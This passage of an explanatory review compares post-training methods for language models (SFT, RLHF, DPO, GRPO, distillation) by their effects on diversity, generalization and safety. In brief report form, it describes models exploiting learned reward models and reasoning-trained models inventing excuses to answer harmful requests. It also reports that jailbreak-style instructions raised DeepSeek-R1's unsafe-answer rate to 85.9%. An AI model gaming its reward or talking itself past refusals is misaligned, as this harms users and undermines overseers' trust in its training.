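Dividing 1 by this probability gives the effective number of answers. Ten equally likely answers have a collision probability of 0.1, so their effective number is 10. The RLHF rows below start from the SFT model:

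| | A | B | C | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.63 |
| After SFT | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.92 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.85 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.39 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 0.25 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.05 |

SFT narrows the answers by removing the unwanted one. RLHF then narrows them further, although both remaining answers are correct, because readers like one more. The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how strong this effect can be. For any two answers,

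π(y₁) / π(y₂) = π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) × exp((r₁ − r₂) / β)

With β at 0.05, as in Kirk and colleagues' experiments, a reward 0.1 higher than another answer's multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 7.4, and a reward 1 higher multiplies it by about 485 million. Real training stops well short of that, but even small errors in the reward model can determine which answer becomes more likely. Because RLHF is mode-seeking, the model can also drop a good answer with little penalty.

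The formula implies that a larger β should preserve more variety. But when Kirk and colleagues tested values from 0.01 to 1, stronger penalties gave less variety among answers to the same prompt and generally worse summaries. They don't explain why. One possibility is that PPO didn't get close to the optimum that the formula describes.

Raters' preferences can also reduce the variety of answers. Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose work Skobelev and colleagues summarize, found that raters tend to prefer text that a base model considers likely, even when the answers are equally correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this "typicality bias" as a preference for familiar text over novel alternatives.

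Suppose raters add a bonus of α × log π₀(y | x) to an answer's true quality r. Substituting the total into the formula for the optimum gives

q(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Without the bonus, two equally good jokes with starting probabilities of 60% and 40% would keep those proportions. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the exponent on π₀ is 5 and the proportions become 88% and 12%. Collecting more ratings wouldn't fix this, because even a perfectly accurate reward model would reproduce the bias.

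Different companies' models can also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) found very uniform outputs across many model families and sizes. Typicality bias could contribute if the models learn from similar web text and the raters share a taste for the familiar. Training on other chatbots' answers could also make models more alike.

### SFT can narrow answers too

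Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six general-purpose models on the Alpaca demonstrations. They measured how much the wording of answers to one prompt overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100. A language model rated quality from 0 to 5. These are the results for OLMo 2 13B, with ordinary SFT and three altered losses:

| | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Overlap, short instructions | Quality, short instructions |
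|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |

Ordinary SFT doubled the overlap between stories and more than tripled it between answers to short instructions. The other models showed the same pattern, except that stories from Qwen3 8B, which its developers had already post-trained, became slightly more varied.

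Klypa and Cherednichenko blame two problems: the model neglects rare patterns in the demonstrations, and it forgets some of the range it learned in pre-training. Focal loss addresses the first by multiplying each token's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the model's probability for the target token. With γ = 2, a token at p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its usual loss, while one at p = 0.1 keeps 81%.

GEM addresses the second problem by computing the loss from a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, the copy might give them 0.94 and 0.06. The model then appears to fit the data well already, so training changes it less and its real probabilities stay more even. TOFU, the researchers' own method, combines both ideas. It reduced the overlap between stories to slightly below the base model's while keeping most of SFT's gain in quality.

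Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 7B through each stage. The table gives changes in variety of meaning within prompts, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Version | SFT | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
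| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both full pipelines. The Think demonstrations came from only two teacher models. The Instruct model started from Think's SFT model and trained on answers from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. These results don't conflict with Kirk and colleagues' findings, because the reinforcement learning here used verifiable rewards rather than a reward model trained on human comparisons. The version that skipped SFT kept its variety but was much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems compared with Think's 93%.

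Skobelev and colleagues show that SFT doesn't have to narrow a model. If p is the distribution of answers in the demonstrations and q is the model's, then

|collision probability of p − collision probability of q| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

SFT reduces this KL divergence, so with enough data the model's variety must approach that of the demonstrations. They tested this on four small Gemma and Qwen chat models, using people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave identical answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level. On a set of programming problems, some models began with more variety than the human solutions and others with less, and SFT moved both groups toward the human level.

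This is compatible with the losses that Klypa and Cherednichenko found, because they compared SFT models with base models, not with the demonstrations. A model trained on uniform examples should give more uniform answers. Developers who want variety can therefore collect demonstrations from many writers or several models, as Karouzos and colleagues recommend.

### Six methods compared

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) extended Kirk and colleagues' comparison to more methods and to safety. The study started from AlpacaFarm's SFT version of LLaMA 7B. Besides PPO and best-of-16, it tested three methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model: direct preference optimization (DPO); KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer; and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss.

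The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a dangerous request. The last column gives the drop in score from familiar prompts to the second unfamiliar set, averaged over five qualities including accuracy, safety and variety.

| Method | Familiar requests | First unfamiliar set | Second unfamiliar set | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% | 19.8 points |
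| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% | 23.4 points |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% | 16.2 points |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% | 15.2 points |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 4.7 points |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% | 7.9 points |

The comparison is unfair to SFT, because its demonstrations included no safety data and the preference data did. Comparing best-of-16 with PPO is more informative, since both used the same reward model. On the second set, best-of-16 still gave harmful answers 73.9% of the time. If each draft independently had a 91.3% chance of being harmful, all 16 would be harmful for only 23% of requests. Either the SFT model's drafts tended to be harmful together, or the reward model often scored a harmful draft above a safe one. Selection can't help when every draft is harmful, but PPO can gradually make refusals more common.

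Every preference method except ORPO scored lower than SFT on variety of meaning. The overall variety scores, which also include wording and logic, were similar.

### Restoring variety when the model is used

Some ways to increase variety need no further training. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Separate requests often return the same joke, but when the model writes a list, the earlier jokes are part of its input, so it can avoid repeating them.

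*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares asking for answers and their probabilities with asking only for all the answers, on questions that have many. When the request was in the user's prompt and allowed up to 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 93.8% of the possible answers if asked for probabilities and 92.4% if not. GPT-4o covered 87.2% if asked for probabilities and 92.8% if not. Asking for a list therefore seems to matter more than asking for probabilities, at least for factual questions, since the test didn't cover creative writing.

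Another option is to raise the temperature, which makes the sampling software choose less likely tokens more often. Janiak and colleagues found that raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 increased variety for every method without lowering accuracy, though answers became less concise. They conclude that temperature can largely offset the loss of variety from preference training. Karouzos and colleagues disagree, citing work by Verine and colleagues (2025) in which temperature could not restore the variety that training had removed. Kirk and colleagues' measurements support this doubt, since they found the large losses of variety at a temperature of 1.

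Developers can also change the preference data. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method, DivPO, that keeps good but rare answers when selecting training data, and another, CRPO, that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

### When narrowing is a fault

Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones. On one set of coding problems, less than 10% of the narrowing remained when they counted only correct answers, so most of it was an improvement, because the model was giving fewer kinds of wrong answers. On math, 57% to 64% of the narrowing remained, and on instructions with checkable requirements, 83% remained.

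Repeated sampling is less useful when a model has lost correct alternatives. On grade-school math, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. Taking the most common answer can also reduce accuracy, as it did for every model on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions.

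For stories, judges preferred the fully post-trained Olmo models to the base model more than 97% of the time, but variety of meaning fell by 63%. That suits a person who wants one good story but may not suit a teacher who needs 30 different ones. The loss of variety is more serious in opinion research, where a model that stands in for survey respondents should reproduce their disagreements. If it always chose the most popular answer, the results would leave out minority views.

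Developers want a model to refuse dangerous requests every time. If it gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, somebody who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one. But reinforcement learning can also make the model refuse harmless prompts. Janiak and colleagues kept PPO's KL divergence from the SFT model below 6 because false refusals rose steeply above that level.

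## The card-game experiment and DeepSeek-R1: rewards for checkable answers

Two papers from January 2025, one on a card-game experiment and the other on how DeepSeek trained its R1 model, show how learning from rewards differs from learning from examples. Both relied on verifiable rewards, the automatic checks that Google also moved toward with Gemini 2.5. The papers provide only indirect evidence about human feedback, because a program that checks arithmetic makes few errors that a model could learn to exploit and doesn't reward answers for sounding good.

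### A card game and a walk through New York

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) asked whether each method teaches a model a rule or only makes it memorize the training data. They used two tasks whose rules they could change after training.

In the card game, the model gets four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each number exactly once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For example, a jack, a queen and two 2s could be solved with 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 in training, but needed 11 + 12 + 2 ÷ 2 in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

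In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through real streets, past named shops and restaurants. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast" and was tested on relative ones such as "slightly left". Each task had a text version and one with images.

All the runs used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model with 11 billion parameters. The team first gave it some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or PPO, using equal amounts of computation. After each answer, a program returned a score and a short message, and the model could try again with its earlier attempts in the prompt. The table gives results under the new rules, as the share of card hands solved or of navigation steps answered correctly:

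| Task under new rules | Shared starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT generally did well under the rules used in training. In the card game with images, however, it did worse than reinforcement learning even under the training rule, and ten more runs with other settings didn't fix this. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT fitted the model mainly to the many tokens of reasoning and too little to the few that name the cards. As training went on, the model got worse at recognizing cards with SFT and better with reinforcement learning.

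The results were similar when the appearance changed. The starting model scored 23.6% on red suits. Training it on black suits lowered that score to 13.7% with SFT and raised it to 41.2% with reinforcement learning. On routes in cities around the world, the starting model scored 16.7%. Training it on routes in New York lowered that score to 11.1% with SFT and raised it to 77.8% with reinforcement learning. The best earlier system had scored 44.0%.

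The title's claim that reinforcement learning "generalizes" is generous for the card game, where the model still failed about 85% of hands under the new rule. The gain also depended on retries. In the text version, it was 0.48 points with one attempt per problem and 5.99 points with ten. SFT's losses are more striking, since the fine-tuned model's 1.3% is far below what it would have scored by guessing among four relative directions. It had probably kept answering in compass directions.

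When the team applied reinforcement learning to the original model in the card game, without SFT first, no run improved. The model wrote long, rambling answers from which the program couldn't extract an equation, so reinforcement learning had no successes to reinforce. After too much SFT, reinforcement learning couldn't restore performance under the new rule, because the model always applied the old one.

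### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

The rule was identical in every training prompt, so a model could ignore it and still predict every target token. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin and colleagues tested whether this explained the failure, using the card game and the Sokoban puzzles. They fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model on 10,000 of the original card-game examples. They then wrote prompts that stated a new value for the face cards but graded the answers by the old value. The Llama model solved 68% of these hands, close to the 71% it solved with ordinary prompts. It could still play the game but had stopped using the stated rule.

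They then changed the examples in two ways. First, they varied the face cards' values from one prompt to the next, without going above 10. Second, they replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. These are the Llama model's results, as the percentage of hands solved:

| Training | Face cards = 10 (old rule) | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
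| SFT, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 82 | 64 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 80 | 18 |
| SFT, both changes | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 92 | 87 | 76 | 65 | 37 |

Varied prompts taught the model to read the rule, but that was not enough for the values 11, 12 and 13, which Chu and colleagues had used, because the model had never practiced arithmetic with those numbers. Worked reasoning raised the score on those values to 86%. In Sokoban, the varied prompts mattered more. After the moves were renamed, the Llama model solved 21% to 43% of puzzles with worked reasoning alone and at least 95% with varied prompts as well. Reinforcement learning kept a lead only on hands of five cards.

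The results show that much of SFT's apparent weakness came from the examples. They are weaker evidence that SFT matches reinforcement learning, because the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning had not learned Sokoban well. It solved only 43% of puzzles of the kind it had practiced, compared with 99% for SFT with worked reasoning.

The worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 answers per problem from it and kept the correct ones as demonstrations, so SFT trained the model to imitate one that had already learned from rewards.

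*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, also proposes changing the data to narrow the gap, in this case by filtering the SFT examples.

### Longer training, better data and stronger models

Ren and colleagues argue that many comparisons stopped SFT too early. They trained Qwen3-14B for one pass over 20,480 math solutions and got the familiar result that math improved a lot but instruction following got worse. When they continued for eight passes, scores on coding, science and instruction following first fell, then recovered and ended above the base model's, so a test at the low point would have suggested that SFT doesn't generalize. Answers grew much longer as scores fell and shorter again as they recovered.

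They also compared different kinds of examples. The first three sets in the table use math problems. The fourth uses Countdown, a game much like the card game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Examples used for SFT | Competition math | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Human solutions of uneven quality | 14.0% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
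| Checked solutions, final steps only | 17.0% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Checked solutions with full reasoning | 66.0% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Countdown with full reasoning | 41.7% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on Countdown examples nearly tripled the model's score in competition math, even though Countdown contains no algebra or physics. The examples include many cases of trying a combination, finding that it fails and going back. Ren and colleagues think the model learned to use this procedure on other kinds of problems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT only memorizes.

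The base model had to be strong enough to benefit. Training on Countdown raised the competition math score of InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker model despite its size, only from 1.7% to 2.3%. Qwen3-1.7B gained little or got worse, even when the team trained it on the math solutions. It produced long answers like those in the examples, but with less success.

Ren and colleagues compared SFT and reinforcement learning using the same base model, questions and number of updates, and SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests. They don't conclude that SFT is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and reinforcement learning is sensitive to how developers design the reward.

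Training on full reasoning also made the models less safe. When asked for something harmful, the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B often generated reasons to answer, such as that the request was "for educational purposes". Such reasons appeared in 67.3% of its responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning and 6.3% for the base model. The training examples were all about math, so the model may have learned to work around obstacles in math problems and then done the same with refusals.

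### Why rewards can disturb less of what a model knew

The card game tests whether a model can apply what it has just learned. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied how much a model forgets as it learns. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry or tool use, and a 7B robot-control model on picking up a can. SFT and reinforcement learning used the same prompts. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

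They trained dozens of versions with each method to compare models that were equally good at the new task. For the language models, they measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left these scores nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them. When the new task was math, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop on these benchmarks.

The French question shows why this can happen. Suppose a program accepts either "Paris." (B) or "The capital of France is Paris." (C) and rejects the quiz question (A). The base model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Any mixture of B and C earns full reward, but some mixtures are closer to the base model than others. Let p be the base model's total probability of passing, here 0.5, and let q(y) = π₀(y) / p for the answers that pass. Then for any policy π that always passes,

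KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π ‖ q) − log p

The first term on the right is never negative, so the closest policy is q itself, at a distance of −log 0.5 = 0.69. It gives B 60% of the time and C 40%, keeping their original proportions. A policy that always gives C is just as accurate, but its distance is −log 0.2 = 1.61.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the closest policy, because it only reinforces answers the model already gives. If the writers always chose C, SFT would move the model more than twice as far as necessary.

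This account implies that SFT should forget little if its examples are close to the model's own answers. To test this, the team trained a small network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the team could calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's existing output. SFT on those labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with rewards matched reinforcement learning, which suggests that the source of the answers mattered more than the algorithm.

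The squared correlation of 0.96 between forgetting and KL divergence comes from this digit task, and it was 0.71 in the language models. Both figures use KL(π₀ ‖ π), the reverse of the direction in the proof, but the proof's direction predicted forgetting in the digit task almost as well, at 0.93.

Staying close to the starting model may also explain part of the card-game result, because a model that changes less is more likely to keep its ability to read a rule. Lin and colleagues added a penalty to SFT for moving away from the starting model, which helped with changed instructions, but less than varied prompts did.

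The tests covered only moderately sized models, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a large shift on one task damages unrelated abilities. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always keep the shift small. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage lowered several benchmark scores, and a reward that favors answers far from the model's usual ones can cause a large shift.

### R1-Zero: rewards without demonstrations

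*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base using rewards and no SFT. Skipping SFT had failed in the card game, but V3-Base was a far stronger model. When training began, it could already solve 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American high school math competition, so training had some successes to reinforce.

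The reward had two equally weighted parts. One was for a correct final answer, which a program checked by comparing it with a known solution or running code against tests. The other was for marking where the reasoning began and ended. DeepSeek used no learned reward model at this stage because it had seen models exploit the errors of such reward models during large training runs.

The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which dispenses with the extra model that PPO uses to estimate progress. For each question, R1-Zero generated 16 answers, and each answer's multiplier was

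(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and only correctness counts, each right answer gets a multiplier of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only 1 is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, none of them changes the model, so training needs questions that the model solves only some of the time.

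Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the training did not reward length. As the model checked its work and tried other approaches, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model developed without demonstrations. However, the model began using "wait" frequently after about step 8,000, and the team doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point, so the longer limit was probably part of the cause.

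The base model had also seen a lot of math and code in pre-training, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether earlier reasoning models were the source of the strategy, the team ran similar training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The newly trained model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had post-trained in the usual way, so rewards alone could evidently produce some of the effect.

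R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions about format, below its base model's 58.6%. Its rewards covered math, code, science and logic questions and gave no credit for clear writing or reasoning in one language.

### Why DeepSeek went back to examples

DeepSeek built the final R1 in four stages, alternating between SFT and reinforcement learning. The first stage was SFT on thousands of worked solutions. R1-Zero had generated the solutions, and the team had kept the correct, readable ones. People and another DeepSeek model had then rewritten them in a conversational style.

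The second stage used reinforcement learning with automatic checks, plus a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a separate test on a smaller model, this language reward kept the reasoning in one language but slightly reduced coding ability.

In the third stage, the team sampled new solutions from the second-stage model and kept about 600,000 that were correct. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, and used the whole set for SFT. In the fourth stage, the team used reinforcement learning again, with automatic checks for reasoning and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

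| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese math olympiad 2024 | Following format instructions | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (rewards only) | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1, stage 1: first examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2: rewards for reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3: 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, stage 4: mixed rewards | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

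Training on the first examples made the model much better at following instructions, but it scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on the AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the lost points. On the Chinese olympiad, however, the final R1 still scored below R1-Zero, so making the reasoning readable may have reduced the model's accuracy.

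In the third stage, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base afresh instead of continuing from the second-stage model. With SFT alone, V3-Base reached 78.1% on the AIME, above the 74.0% of the second-stage model whose solutions it was copying. Filtering helped, since the examples included only correct solutions while the second-stage model still made mistakes.

Guo and colleagues say the training alternates between examples and reinforcement learning because developers can reliably check some kinds of answers but not others. Reinforcement learning lets a model find better ways to reason than people would write down, but it needs a dependable reward. No such reward exists for creative writing and open questions, so training has to rely more on examples there.

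When DeepSeek relied too long on a learned reward in one run, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The team therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the fourth stage's 1,700 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, adds that this was feasible because the earlier stages had already established the model's reasoning.

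The fourth stage of R1's training is the most like RLHF, and it brought the largest gain on open-ended requests, from 62.1 to 87.6. But DeepSeek-V3, not people, supplied the comparisons for the helpfulness model. It judged each pair of answers four times, and the team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference.

R1 was less safe than V3, a chat model that DeepSeek had made from the same base. Without an external filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of direct harmful requests and V3 to 17.6%. When the requests included instructions designed to defeat safety training, the rates were 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. The two models differed in many ways, but the result is consistent with Ren and colleagues' finding that long reasoning can weaken refusals.

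### Distillation compared with direct reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also used its 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models. To see whether a smaller model could do as well by learning from rewards itself, the team trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on math, code and science. Both versions in the table began from the same base model:

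| Test | Reinforcement learning | SFT on R1's examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

SFT scored higher than reinforcement learning on every test, by 25.6 points on the AIME. The small model may rarely produce a good solution to a hard problem by itself, while the examples contain solutions from a much larger model. In DeepSeek's early work on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning made the answers longer and more repetitive but no more accurate.

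Distillation worked even for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters and scored 28.9% on the AIME, three times the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Qwen3-1.7B did poorly in the study by Ren and colleagues, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because DeepSeek used about 40 times as many examples and started from a model specialized in math.

The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. DeepSeek reports 147,000 GPU-hours for R1: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the SFT data and 41,000 for training R1 itself. A developer who can copy an existing teacher avoids most of that computation, but somebody has to train the teacher first. Guo and colleagues expect that going beyond the best existing models will still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning. They also note that reinforcement learning after distillation could improve the small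 models substantially.

People wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations, and the rewards came afterward. R1's first examples were edited solutions from R1-Zero, and most of its later ones came from a model that had just been trained with reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues got similar results when they used R1 instead of a Qwen model to write their math solutions. When SFT on such data does as well as reinforcement learning, the result is partly due to the rewards used to train the teacher model. The student may also pick up the teacher's other traits.

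## Direct preference optimization: learning from preferences without a reward model

InstructGPT's second stage added both preference data and reinforcement learning, so its 73% win rate over the SFT model doesn't show which of the two helped. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can separate their effects because it trains a model directly on preference data, without a reward model or newly generated answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the same objective as RLHF.

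### Turning the RLHF objective into a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the best possible policy for the KL-penalized objective:

q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In RLHF, developers have a reward and look for the policy. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best one. Taking the logarithm of both sides and rearranging gives

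r(x, y) = β × log(q(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) is impossible to calculate in practice, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l,

r(x, w) − r(x, l) = β × log(q(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − β × log(q(l | x) / π₀(l | x))

The last step replaces q with π, the policy in training. If m stands for the resulting difference, or margin, the loss on one comparison has the same form as the loss for a reward model:

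m = β × log(π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − β × log(π(l | x) / π₀(l | x))

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−m)))

The policy therefore also serves as a reward model. The reward it implies for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when this stage began.

Take the French question again, with a model that answers "Paris." (B) 60% of the time and "The capital of France is Paris." (C) 40% of the time after SFT. A labeler prefers C, and β is 1:

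| | B | C | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Partway | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Later | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

In the middle row, C has become 1.25 times as likely and B 0.83 times as likely. The logarithms are 0.22 and −0.18, so the margin is about 0.41.

If 73 of 100 labelers prefer C, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 1, shown in the last row, which matches the RLHF optimum for the same preferences. But if the data has only one comparison and C won, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Most datasets have only one judgment per pair, so developers usually keep DPO runs short and the learning rate low.

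### How DPO differs from SFT on the preferred answers

Developers could also discard the rejected answers and run SFT on the preferred ones. The directions of improvement for one comparison are:

SFT: ∇ log π(w | x)

DPO: β × (1 − p) × [∇ log π(w | x) − ∇ log π(l | x)]

Here p is the probability that the current policy's implied rewards assign to the actual winner. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. The factor 1 − p is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model's output degenerate.

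The subtraction also changes what the model learns. Suppose the preferred answer is "The capital of France is Paris" and the rejected one is "The capital of France is Lyon". SFT makes every word of the preferred answer more likely, including the five words that both answers share. In DPO the shared words cancel, so the update depends only on the choice between "Paris" and "Lyon".

In tests on Reddit summaries, DPO significantly improved the SFT model, but further SFT on the preferred summaries did not. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and PPO may not have been at its strongest. On dialogue, a publicly available PPO model with about 6 billion parameters did no better than Pythia-2.8B, a smaller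 base model.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other, so the loss can fall even when both answers become less likely. In the French example, suppose B drops from 60% to 2%, C drops from 40% to 8% and some other answer takes the remaining 90%. The margin is then 1.79 and the loss is 0.15, which is lower than in any row of the table. Yet the model gives the preferred answer, C, only a fifth as often as before.

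*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a similar example with three answers. DPO can reach its minimum loss with a policy that gives 90% of its probability to an answer missing from the comparisons. RLHF can't reach its optimum with that policy if the starting model never gives that answer, because the KL penalty covers everything the policy generates. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods share an optimum only under an implicit condition, and that otherwise they optimize different objectives.

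This also happens in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement. They used DPO to train small models on a single prompt with one-word answers and measured the largest drop in the preferred word's probability, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred word | Other words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
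| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Some of the probability went to harmless variants such as "no" in lower case, but some went to words with the opposite meaning.

This happens because the two answers are similar. A language model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by how well its vector matches the model's internal state. DPO moves that state in the direction of the preferred vector minus the rejected one. In a toy example where "No" is preferred to "Never", let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.2, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0), where the first number stands for disagreement and the second for emphasis. "No" minus "Never" is (−0.2, −1). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −0.2, of "Never" by −1.24 and of "Yes" by +0.2. "No" gains on "Never", as intended,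 but "Yes" gains on both. The example leaves out changes to the token vectors, which would also affect the scores.

The same effect can weaken safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference data to try to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs of answers with the most similar internal representations prevented this, and worked better than the common remedy of adding an SFT term to the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that preferred answers also become less likely on test prompts, and notes that popular datasets make the problem more likely. In UltraFeedback, for example, several models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks the winner and the loser, which are often similar.

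### The same data with and without reinforcement learning

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made the most direct comparison. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model with an average score of 56.8 on 11 benchmarks, and trained it with each method on the same preference data:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
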